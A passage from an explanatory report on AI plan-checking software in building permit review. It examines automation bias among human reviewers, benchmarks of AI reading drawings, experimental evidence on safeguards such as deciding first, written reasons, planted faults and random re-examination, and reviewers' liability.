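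Some cities may have dropped the second check altogether. In a slide in the LA County presentation, Archistar's founder claims that the software reduces the number of technical reviews from three or more to one, and that some cities, unnamed in the slide, allow fully automated approval with no technical review. In such a city, automation bias is no longer an issue, and the quality of the result depends entirely on the software.

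### When applicants fix the flagged faults first

In Seattle's trial, reviewers received the drawings with all their faults. When applicants run the software first, they fix what it flags, so any remaining faults of the kinds it checks for are ones it marked as compliant.

Suppose that reviewers in Seattle required 200 corrections on the 57 applications, or 3.5 per application. If the applicants had used CivCheck first and fixed everything it flagged, 1.4 per application would have remained. This would improve the buildings even before the city reviewed the drawings, but the remaining faults would be rarer and so easier for reviewers to miss. Reviewers would also no longer see the faults CivCheck had caught. They would see only clean drawings and an occasional fault that CivCheck had missed, which they would notice only if they looked for it.

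The number of false passes could also rise. In Honolulu, applicants revise their files and have CivCheck scan them again until the application meets all of its requirements, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *Getting Started With CivCheck*. Most will do this by fixing the design, but each new scan is another chance for the software to misread a faulty stair as a sound one, and after that the applicant has no reason to change the stair. Seattle's figures wouldn't include this effect because applicants didn't use the tool in its trial.

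### Fewer corrections and shorter reviews

The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* reports large improvements, based on a comparison of 19 residential permits that went through CivCheck with 17 that didn't.

| Average per permit | Without CivCheck | With CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 23.5 | 7.7 |
| Review time | 73 days | 32.5 days |
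| Review cycles | 3.4 | 1.4 |

CivCheck was still voluntary when the city published these figures, so the applicants who used it may have been more careful or had simpler projects. The samples are also small. But such a large drop in corrections probably reflects some real improvement in the drawings, since the software is meant to help applicants find their mistakes.

However, less careful reviewing would also reduce the number of corrections. The count can't distinguish that from better drawings, and the Home Office's refusal rates had a similar limitation. If better drawings account for the whole drop, reviewers who see copies without the watermark should also find about eight things to correct.

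The same problem affects the figures for staff time. The City of Austin says that in preliminary testing, the software halved the time staff spent on zoning review. It calls the software "highly accurate" but gives no error rate. Reviewers may have needed less time because the drawings had fewer faults to write up. They may also have stopped measuring distances that the software had already measured. Skipping those measurements could be a sensible way to save time if the software is almost always right, but the city would need the error rate to know.

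Denver expects to save reviewers' time as well. In March 2026, its council approved a five-year contract for CivCheck worth about $4.6 million. Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026) reports that city official Robert Peek told council members that results elsewhere included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" and up to 70% less reviewer time. Seattle was one of the cities Peek named, but its design checks agreed with reviewers 91.7% of the time. The 99% figure may come from another city or a narrower set of checks.

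Staff in Denver will still do the final review, but there are fewer of them. Denverite's *Denver hopes $4.6M for artificial intelligence will speed up development* (2026) reports that the city's planning department had lost 19 workers and 40 vacant positions, and that at least three plan review specialists were among those laid off. A spokesperson for the mayor said the software would not lead to further layoffs. The city has also promised to finish its reviews within 180 days and may refund up to $10,000 when it misses that deadline. Under these pressures, reviewers could save time by checking items the software has passed less carefully, though none of this shows that they will.

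### How well AI reads drawings

Neither CivCheck nor Archistar seems to have published an independent test of how well its software finds building-code faults. Researchers have tested general-purpose AI models on similar drawings, and the results suggest which kinds of faults these tools might wrongly pass.

In *AECV-Bench*, Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to count the bedrooms, toilets, doors and windows on 120 floor plans. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. It counted bedrooms correctly on 89% of the plans and toilets on 82%, but doors on only 39% and windows on 34%. On a separate set of questions about text in drawings, the best models were up to 95% accurate.

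This is probably because plans usually label bedrooms and bathrooms in words, while doors and windows are symbols made of lines and arcs. An exact count is a strict standard, and Gemini's door counts were off by an average of only 15%, but missing a single item can make a safety check wrong. A program that finds nine of a building's ten bedroom windows could pass the building even if the tenth is too small to escape through.

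*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on real construction documents, some of which contained planted errors. In one task, the agents had to find notes that didn't match the part of the drawing they pointed to. They scored 100% when the text alone revealed the error, but 5% when they had to follow the line from the note to the drawing. These results come from only two drawings of the first kind and ten of the second, each tried with four models.

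When the agents had to judge whether contractors' documents complied with the project's drawings and specifications, they made the opposite mistake and reported many problems that weren't there. The best average score was 23 out of 100. Nomic, the company that created the benchmark, included its own tools in the test. Those tools often helped agents find the right sheet but didn't solve the problem of following lines.

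The models in both benchmarks date from late 2025 and early 2026, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the percentages are probably out of date. Neither benchmark tested compliance with a building code. Commercial plan checkers may also do better than general-purpose models because their makers can design them for a limited set of drawings and rules.

*Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) describes a system in which one model finds the scale, identifies the parts of the building and decides whether they comply. The researchers tried it on only two floor plans, too few to estimate how often it would be wrong. In CivCheck, a reviewer can trace a false pass to a misread number or a gap in a rule. A model that also makes the decision could read every number correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

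If commercial tools share the weakness with symbols, they could miss the most common faults in Seattle's ordinance/structural reviews, which involve smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, because drawings often show these alarms as small symbols. An experienced reviewer can recognise an alarm symbol at a glance, so may easily catch the faults that the software misses. But nobody has measured which faults plan reviewers tend to miss, and a reviewer who trusts the pass mark may not look at the ceiling plan.

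## Measures that have been tried to keep checkers looking

To get reviewers to look at the ceiling plan even though the software has passed it, a building department could hide the software's mark until they have decided, change how much effort disagreeing takes or how it affects their pay, show them the software's reasons, or plant faults for them to find. Researchers have tested most of these measures on radiologists, students and paid volunteers, and some of the most obvious ones made no measurable difference.

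### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a reviewer measures a stair before seeing the software's result, a pass mark can't lead them to skip the measurement. This is a blind check, except that the reviewer can change their mind after seeing the result.

Buçinca and colleagues ran an influential early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. To make the others think first, the researchers had them choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to load, or ask for it.

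| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI and explanation at once | AI after forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced thinking cut the dependence *a* in the THERP formula from about 0.84 to 0.45. But it recovered less than half of the performance lost to the AI's mistakes, and the overall result hardly changed. Judging from the figures, people who had to think first did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. They seem to have relied less on the AI in general and to have been only partly able to tell when they should rely on it. The three kinds of forced thinking worked about equally well.

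Participants found the forced versions more complex, but the difference in how much they wanted to use them was not statistically significant. Those who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A department that chose its review screen by reviewers' preference could therefore end up with the one that makes them least careful.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

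| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding before they saw the AI's result made the radiologists less likely to follow a flag. It made no clear difference to what they reported when there was no flag, the case that resembles a pass mark. Similarly, in the English screening records, seeing a colleague's flag influenced the second reader, but seeing a pass did not.

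The absence of a flag may have had some effect. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Among findings just below that threshold, at 55% to 59%, radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported 20%, and those who decided first reported 25%. At 60% to 65%, the shares were 48% and 40%. The AI was almost equally confident on either side of the threshold, so most of the jump in reporting must come from the flag. The gap between the two groups below the threshold is what we would expect if the absence of a flag discouraged people from looking, but it is small enough to be chance.

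The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they rejected some correct advice. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. The extra step didn't slow them down, though, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

Other early results were mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 study by Green and Chen as showing that people and AI perform better together when people decide before seeing the AI's answer, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. In the mammogram experiment with six radiologists, deciding first lowered the share of wrong recommendations they followed by only about two percentage points. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers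 have found forced thinking makes automation bias worse.

### Newer tests of the order

The largest recent trial with professionals found no benefit from deciding first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through difficult cases. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

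The AI by itself scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so relying on it was mostly a good strategy. Doctors can also have a high average score while catching few of the AI's mistakes, so these scores don't show that seeing the AI first is safe when the AI is wrong. Doctors took 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 with it second. That difference became significant only when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. More than nine in ten doctors in both groups enjoyed using the tool and said they would use it at work.

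Letting the human go first may also influence the AI. In the trial, the doctors pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that those answers affected an analysis that was supposed to be independent. A language model that could read a reviewer's notes might have the same problem, though fixed rules like CivCheck's wouldn't.

Deciding first probably protects people only when they are sure of their decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved reasoning puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they switched to it 82% of the time when least confident in their own answer and 36% when most confident. The veterinary radiologists, who switched about 5% of the time, were experts doing their usual work. A new plan reviewer who thinks a stair looks too steep may behave more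 like the puzzle solvers.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that, among 278 online shoppers, an AI summary of customer reviews had more influence when people read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more, which suggests that people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Opinions about a dog leash have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether order caused mistakes.

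In plan review, deciding before seeing the software's result means doing the whole review without it, which loses most of the time the software was supposed to save. PRAIM's safety net limits the lost time by interrupting radiologists only when the software's result differs from theirs. Eisemann and colleagues report a median of 99 seconds for the examinations it interrupted.

### The effort of disagreeing

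A department that shows checkers the AI's mark from the start can still change how much work it takes to reject that mark. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the experiment with 2,784 participants mentioned in the opening section. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. Half the participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

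Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to type one, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Having to supply the right figure may have made people check that they had one before rejecting a figure.

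This complicates the case for making pass marks as easy as possible to overrule. Reviewers would probably catch more false passes, but they would also order more corrections to sound designs. Overall accuracy is a poor way to weigh the two because it counts them equally, although a false correction only delays the applicant and a missed fire separation can kill someone. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, whereas most passes in plan review are right, so a measure that prevents false corrections would look even better there.

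Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another supply the corrections. That would remove the incentive to accept a wrong answer, but they didn't test it.

The kind of mistake affected how often participants caught it far more than the typing did. They caught about 82% of figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. No change to the screen will help a reviewer who doesn't know the exception in the code that makes a pass wrong.

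*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes an experiment that added effort to both accepting and rejecting AI suggestions. Students in a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, half of them deliberately flawed. For example, one contained invented references and another recommended irrelevant data. The 129 students in the comparison were randomly assigned either to just accept or reject each suggestion or to also write down why.

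Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who didn't. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86% compared with 81%, so they weren't just rejecting more of everything. This is a large improvement for a simple measure. Accepting a suggestion took as much writing as rejecting it, which avoids the imbalance in *Bias in the Loop*.

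But many of the reasons were superficial, and each student wrote only eight. Seattle's trial averaged 22 results per application, and a reviewer who had to justify every one might soon paste the same sentence each time. Visa officers in Croydon, who had to record reasons for approvals, sometimes used standard text that cited the green rating.

### Bonuses and sceptics

Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic payment of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already trying or because they thought they had little chance of winning it. Other incentives may still work, since holding Skitka's students accountable for accuracy did reduce their errors.

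Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 participants took the survey, and researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better checkers. The result still gives a department some reason not to leave testing a new tool to the staff who lobbied for it.

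### The software's reasons

The best randomised test of explanations as a safeguard comes from medicine, and it found that they gave no protection. Vendors often present them as a safeguard because a reviewer who can see why the software passed a stair should be able to spot faulty reasoning.

A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* tested the effect of explaining an AI's predictions. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard AI and its explanations and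 fell by 11.3 points with the biased AI. Explanations did not offset that loss of accuracy.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations didn't help clinicians recover after a biased AI misled them. The fault should have been easy to see, because the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

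A smaller experiment had a similar result. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction. Adding the highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone.

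Explanations may even do harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that written explanations supporting an AI's answer cause over-reliance, because people believe plausible text without examining its logic. The programmers who judged AI-written tests had a similar problem when an explanation left out one of the conditions.

None of these experiments rules out that a simpler kind of explanation could help by giving the checker something to compare. A reviewer who reads "complies with the stair requirements" is expected to trust the software, but one who reads "steps 7.5 inches high, limit 7.75" can check the first number against the drawing. The pharmacists who did well with an AI had the correct pill on the screen next to the photograph. No one has tested whether plan reviewers would make the comparison.

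### Warnings that the software can be wrong

A warning is easy to add, but there is little reason to expect it to help much. The word "Verify" next to every instruction had no effect on Skitka's students, and the medical students who missed most of the prescribing errors had been told to double-check everything.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) offers an explanation from research on warnings. People get used to a message that appears with every output, whatever the risk, and stop paying attention to it. They may also read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. If so, a warning on every pass mark could be worse than none. A warning shown only on the few passes the software was least sure of might stay effective.

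### Rare faults and planted ones

All the measures so far are meant to change how people respond to software. The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things because they are rare, would remain even if reviewers ignored the software. Cymek describes it as a concern in mammography and baggage screening.

Good software makes the effect worse by removing most of the faults before the human check. The invented reviewer from the opening section handles 1,000 items, 50 of which contain a fault. The software wrongly flags 95 sound items in every case below.

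| Faults the software finds | Faults left among the passed items | Share of passed items with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| 35 of 50 | 15 of 870 | 1.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 5 of 860 | 0.6% |
| 49 of 50 | 1 of 856 | 0.1% |

As faults become rarer, the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them but still miss fewer in total. If the catch rate fell from 60% in the second row to 20% in the third, the reviewer would miss six faults in the second row and four in the third.

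Airports try to counter the effect by making threats seem less rare. Their X-ray systems insert fake images of threats into pictures of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. Because the system inserts the fakes itself, it can also record which ones the screener missed.

To bring the share in the third row back up to the original 5%, someone would have to add 40 planted faults to the five real ones. Most of the faults the reviewer found would then be planted. Planting only a handful would take much less work, but it would hardly change how rare faults seem to the reviewer.

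Planted threats can measure vigilance, but the experiments on automation give mixed evidence on whether they also improve it. Parasuraman's volunteers caught many more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, which gave them reason to stay alert. In *Bias in the Loop*, however, half the participants started with three wrong figures and half with three correct ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven.

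The difference may arise because people learn little from errors they don't notice. The programmers who saw the results of their first three solutions were more effective at checking in the next three, though practice may explain some of that. If the feedback caused the improvement, planting a fault without telling reviewers when they missed it would lose most of the benefit.

Planted faults can also train reviewers too narrowly. For example, smoke alarms are easy to delete from a drawing, so a reviewer may see that fault often and become good at finding it, but no better at finding others.

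The idea has spread beyond airports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mention proposals for employers to test staff periodically or run "reliance drills" that reveal whether staff rely too heavily on AI. They add that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on context.

### Re-examining a tenth of the negatives

Planted faults test people on invented mistakes, so to learn about real ones, an organisation has to recheck work that has already passed. American law has long required this for cervical smears, which are slides of cells that laboratory workers examine for signs of cancer or its precursors.

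Federal regulations require a laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the cases its screeners have judged negative. The selection must include some randomly chosen cases and some from patients at higher than average risk, and the laboratory must finish the review before it reports results for the selected cases. The regulations also cap each person's workload at 100 slides in 24 hours, examined over no less than eight hours, which allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

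The regulations set 100 slides as an absolute maximum and forbid laboratories to use that number as a performance target. By contrast, managers in Croydon expected visa officers to reach their daily figures. A cap removes one reason for rushing, though it can't make anyone look carefully.

Re-examining a random tenth of the slides judged negative leaves most missed cases undetected. Suppose a laboratory has judged 10,000 slides negative and 50 of them are actually abnormal. A random 1,000 will contain about five of the 50. If the second examiner catches 80% of those, the laboratory finds four, and 46 women still receive a false negative result. Choosing some of the slides from high-risk patients finds more of the missed cases, but not those on slides that nobody re-examines.

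The alternative is rapid review, in which someone looks briefly at every negative slide. Re-examining 1,000 slides at 4.8 minutes each takes 80 hours, which would allow 29 seconds for each of the 10,000. Rapid review would find more of the missed cases than re-examining the 1,000 if it caught more than 8% of them, or at least five of the 50.

That is easy to beat, so rapid review is probably the better way to find missed cases. How much better depends on what an examiner can see in 29 seconds. The examiner also has to search thousands of slides that a colleague has already passed for something present in one out of 200, which makes it hard to stay alert.

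A random sample is better for estimating how many cases were missed, because every slide has a known chance of selection and gets a full examination. The estimate is rough when mistakes are rare. If a laboratory finds four missed cases in a sample of 1,000 slides, it can only conclude that re-examining all 10,000 would find between about 10 and 100.

It will also be too low if the second examiner misses abnormalities, which is likely when they know the slide has already passed. A laboratory could measure how often this happens by planting slides known to be abnormal, without telling the examiner which they are.

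### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks measures meant to improve the check by how strong the evidence is that they reduce the number of wrong results people accept. The measures in the last three rows have evidence against them, or at least none in their favour.

| Measure | Main evidence | Wrong results accepted | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Several experiments, some with professionals | Fewer, at least for wrong flags and suggestions | Requires a full human check; people also use less of the AI's good advice |
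| A written reason for every decision | One randomised experiment with 129 students | Far fewer | Reasons may become routine |
| Removing the extra work of rejecting a result | One randomised experiment with 2,784 people | Fewer | More sound results rejected |
| Planting faults to keep people alert | Indirect and mixed | Unclear | Many needed to make faults feel common |
| Explanations | One large randomised study and a smaller experiment | No clear change | May make wrong answers more convincing |
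| A small bonus for accuracy | One randomised experiment with 2,784 people | No meaningful change | Larger or likelier rewards untested |
| Reminders and warnings | One experiment with 144 students, and theory | No change | People stop noticing them |

The evidence at the top of the table is weaker for plan review than it looks. Most of the benefit from having checkers decide before seeing the AI's result came when the AI flagged or suggested something wrong, and the one comparison with professionals found no clear effect when the AI flagged nothing. Requiring written reasons may deserve the first trial in a permit office, even though only one experiment supports it, because it takes less work than a full unaided review and applies to passes as well as flags.

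Random re-examination and planted faults belong in a separate group because their main value is in showing how good the check is. The case for them is stronger than for anything in the table because it doesn't depend on a theory of what motivates reviewers. Re-examination estimates how many real faults remain after everyone has passed the work. Planted faults measure the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

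## Setting up and testing the human check in a plan review office

Written reasons, planted faults and random re-examination all take staff time, so a department has to decide where to use them. This section uses an imaginary department with invented working times, but the error rate of its software is the one Seattle measured.

The office receives 57 applications a month for townhouses and other small homes, the same number as in Seattle's main trial. The drawings contain 200 faults of the kinds the software checks for, which is the middle of the three totals that fit Seattle's percentages. The software returns 1,119 passes, 81 of them false. If reviewers catch 90% of the false passes, about eight faults a month end up in approved drawings, compared with about 32 if they catch 60%.

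Under the break-even rule, a 60% catch rate is slightly too low. A reviewer who finds 85% of faults without software would find 170 of the 200. With the software, the total is 168 at a 60% catch rate and 192 at 90%.

### Sorting items by consequence and coverage

How carefully a person should check an item depends on what happens if everyone misses a fault in it, and on how much of the requirement the software tests. That coverage can be uneven. Of the 67 checks the City of Seattle lists, 20 concern zoning and 14 concern fire and smoke, but only two are structural. Those two cover the design criteria and the foundation drainage, so none tests whether a beam is strong enough.

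The list of what the software covers also has to be accurate. Seattle's table of common errors includes tree size, which was wrong or missing in eight of 12 sampled applications, but the published list of 67 checks doesn't. A reviewer who relied on the list wouldn't know whether the software had checked tree sizes.

The imaginary department sorts its items into four groups.

| Items | If everyone misses a fault | Software's coverage | Human check | Minutes per application before software | Minutes with software |
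|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural design | Collapse or costly repair | Almost none | Blind | 60 | 60 |
| Smoke alarms, fire separation | Deaths in a fire | Partial | Blind | 20 | 20 |
| Stairs, guards, escape windows | Injury or a blocked escape | Good | Full, with the result visible | 15 | 10 |
| Lot coverage, yards, parking | Dispute or redesign | Good | Sampled, after a trial period | 25 | 5 |

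The software saves no time on structural design because it tests almost none of it. The department hides the two structural marks until the reviewer has finished, so that nobody takes "design criteria: compliant" to mean that the whole structure complies. Seattle's structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues about AI's ability to assess complex engineering.

For alarms and fire separation, the reviewer marks each alarm on the floor plan and measures the distances before the software shows its result. If the results differ, the reviewer looks again. Deciding first prevents reviewers from skipping the check because of a pass mark, though the evidence that it helps them catch false passes is weak. The software may also misread alarm symbols, and Seattle's reviewers asked for a check on fire-resistant roofs, which suggests that the software's coverage of fire protection was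 incomplete. With this procedure, the department gives up any time savings on these items.

If the office can do only one of these two blind checks, it should choose fire separation, because a builder can't realistically move a finished house that stands too close to its neighbour. A site inspector may notice a missing smoke alarm, and the builder can add one in minutes.

For stairs, the screen shows the step height that the software read and the maximum allowed. The reviewer finds the height on the drawing and types it in. This is quicker than a blind check because the software has already found the right sheet, and it is harder to do without paying attention than clicking "approve". But no one has tested it in plan review, and a hurried reviewer could copy the software's number.

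Lot coverage, the share of the lot that buildings occupy, is a better candidate for sampling because the software only has to compare two areas with a limit and a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. The department plans to check one application in five, but only if the software first proves reliable on this item. Until then, reviewers check every application, because sampling would miss the false passes outside the sample. If reviewers catch 85% of false passes in a fifth of the applications, they catch 17% of the total. Lot coverage was also the most common zoning fault in Seattle, found in nine of 12 sampled applications.

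Once it does, its reviewers will save 25 minutes per application, or about 24 hours a month, 19 of them from zoning. That is modest compared with the three-quarters of a full-time product manager, or roughly 130 hours a month, that Seattle estimates a larger pilot would need. A big city would spread this work over many more applications, but a small one probably can't justify the software by the staff time saved alone. It would also need to count the additional faults found or the time applicants save.

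### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To find out whether pass marks make its reviewers less careful, the department needs drawings with known faults that the software has passed. The best way to get them is to run the software alongside normal reviews first, as Seattle did, and copy the false passes it produces into test drawings. Invented faults take less work to create, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the software's real mistakes.

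The department prepares 30 sets of drawings with three such faults in each, 90 in total. Two reviewers check each set, one with the software's marks and one without. Each of the department's ten reviewers checks six sets, three with the marks and three without. This spreads the harder drawings and the better reviewers evenly between the two kinds of check.

The number 90 comes from a standard formula. If the true catch rates are *p*₁ without the marks and *p*₂ with them, the number of planted errors needed in each group is about

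*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. For catch rates of 84% and 66%, close to those of the students who inspected circuit boards alone and with a robot, the formula gives 87 in each group, and a slightly more exact version gives 90. To detect a drop half as large, from 84% to 75%, the department would need more than 300 in each group.

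Even 90 is a minimum, because the formula treats every planted error as a separate test, but a reviewer in a hurry may miss all three errors in a set. If misses in the same set have a correlation of only 0.1, the number needed rises to about 108.

A drop from 84% to 66% would matter because reviewers would miss about 28 of the 81 false passes each month instead of 13. If the test finds no difference, the department can conclude that a drop this large is unlikely, but not that the marks are harmless.

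The department shouldn't use the results to rank its staff. Each reviewer sees only nine planted errors with the marks, so someone who finds six could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to over 90%.

If checking the covered items takes an hour per set, the 60 reviews take 60 hours, which is about what the software saves in two and a half months. Putting one fault in each set instead of three would triple the hours but be more realistic. Three is about twice Seattle's average of 1.4 false passes per application, and reviewers who keep finding faults may become more alert than usual. The department could compromise by mixing in some sets without faults.

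### Keeping planted errors out of permits

Reviewers are also more alert when they know they are being tested, so the department may want to put test drawings into the normal queue. It should tell staff that it does this, but not which applications are tests.

An office that tests its reviewers with planted faults must never add one to a real applicant's drawings. If the reviewer missed it, the city could approve a dangerous building, and if the reviewer caught it, the applicant would receive a correction for a mistake they didn't make. It is safer to add the fault to a copy of an old application, remove the names and professional seals, and give the copy a number that the permit system can't turn into a permit. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the tests, stops any letters to applicants and withdraws each set of test drawings as soon as the reviewer has decided. At the end,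 that person accounts for every copy, including any that reviewers sent to other teams.

### Re-reviewing items that everyone has passed

To estimate how many real faults remain in approved drawings, the department takes a random sample of items that both the software and a reviewer have passed. A second reviewer checks them without knowing the earlier results. The department should mix in some items with known faults, because a second reviewer given only approved items would know what to expect.

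Suppose the second reviewer finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen items. If 1% of all approved items were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The department can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. This assumes the second reviewer catches every fault. If they catch only 84%, the limit is about 1.2%.

In the imaginary department, 300 items would contain about two faults if reviewers had caught 90% of the false passes, and about nine if they had caught 60%. A sample of this size is therefore usually large enough to distinguish a good second check from a poor one. Checking the sample takes 25 hours at five minutes per item.

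However, a low average can hide a high rate for one kind of item. With about 22 results per application, only about 14 of the 300 would concern smoke alarms. Finding no faults in 14 items rules out only rates above about 19%. To show that the alarm rate is below 1%, the department would have to re-review 300 alarm results, which would take more than five months of applications at 57 a month.

### Agreement rates, review times and click logs

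Of the figures that departments will be tempted to take from their software, the rate at which reviewers agree with passes is the most misleading, because it goes up as checking gets worse. In the imaginary department, reviewers who catch 90% of the false passes agree with 93.5% of all passes. Those who catch 60% agree with 95.7%, and those who approve everything without looking agree with 100%.

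Review times and logs of opened sheets can't replace the tests either. The students who followed a robot took as long as those working alone but missed more defects, and a log can prove that a reviewer skipped a check but not that they did one well.

These records are easy to collect and can help a department decide where to test first. A sudden fall in review time after a software update would be a good reason to run a planted-error test early.

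### When a full check costs too much

A reasonable argument against checking every pass is that it could lengthen plan review. The City of Seattle reports that projects like the ones in its trial took a median of 161 days to get through review. A builder with a $500,000 loan at 8% pays about $3,300 in interest for each additional month. More careful reviewers also issue more corrections, and each new cycle takes about a month, even when the fault is a few square feet of lot coverage.

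Careful checking doesn't always cause delay, though. Extra time spent on stairs doesn't hold up the applicant if the drainage team is still working. The more general problem is staff time. Checking zoning in full takes the imaginary department 19 hours a month more than sampling it. In that time, its reviewers could do the structural review, which the software can't help with, for 19 more homes.

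Under the earlier rule, a check that takes *C* minutes and finds a share *d* of errors is worth making if the software's passes are wrong more often than *C* / (*d* × *L*), where *L* is the number of minutes lost to a missed error. If checking lot coverage takes four minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error leads to 100 minutes of redrawing, the threshold is 5%. Seattle's average of about 7% is above that, so the department should check lot coverage on every application until it has evidence that the software does better on this item.

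The department can get that evidence during the trial period by having reviewers check lot coverage blind. If they find no faults in the first 60 passes, a fault rate above 5% is unlikely, and the department can start sampling. But if a missed error would be discovered only after the builder had poured the foundation, and would add 2,000 minutes of work, the threshold falls to 0.25%. Showing that the software meets it would take about 1,200 passes without a fault.

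Sampling is therefore the better choice when mistakes are rare, cheap to fix and likely to surface before they become expensive. It isn't a good choice for fire separation, however short-staffed the department is. A new version of the software or a change in the building code can introduce new errors, so earlier evidence in favor of sampling no longer holds. After either change, the department should return to full checks until it has tested the item again.

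### The designer, the reviewer and the city

If the software passes a stair that is too steep, the reviewer approves it and someone falls, the person who designed the stair usually bears the most responsibility.

American engineers work under a principle called responsible charge. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, cites a definition of it as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them doesn't meet this definition, so an engineer can't satisfy it by looking over a finished design from an AI. A city's plan reviewer also sees the drawings only after they are prepared, so the reviewer isn't in responsible charge of the design either.

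State rules can be more specific. According to *Ethics Program 2026* (NCDOT, 2026), training material from North Carolina's transport department, engineers in that state must have full professional knowledge of the work they certify and the authority to change or reject it.

ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study of engineering firms, finds that the licensed engineer remains responsible for engineering decisions however a firm uses AI. In a 2025 statement, NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards for engineers and surveyors, says professionals must independently check AI output before using it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed this statement on to licensees in its letter *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law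 or rule. The NCEES statement doesn't specify how thorough an independent check has to be, or whether the checker may see the AI's answer first.

A plan reviewer who misses a fault is much less exposed to liability. *Subsection 104.8*, from the Massachusetts Board of Building Regulations and Standards, relieves building officials and code employees of personal liability for damage if they act "in good faith and without malice". A document from the Florida Building Commission contains almost the same wording. Neither passage mentions software. The wording seems to protect an honest mistake made after a real check, but a court might not extend that protection to a reviewer who approved pass marks without opening the drawings.

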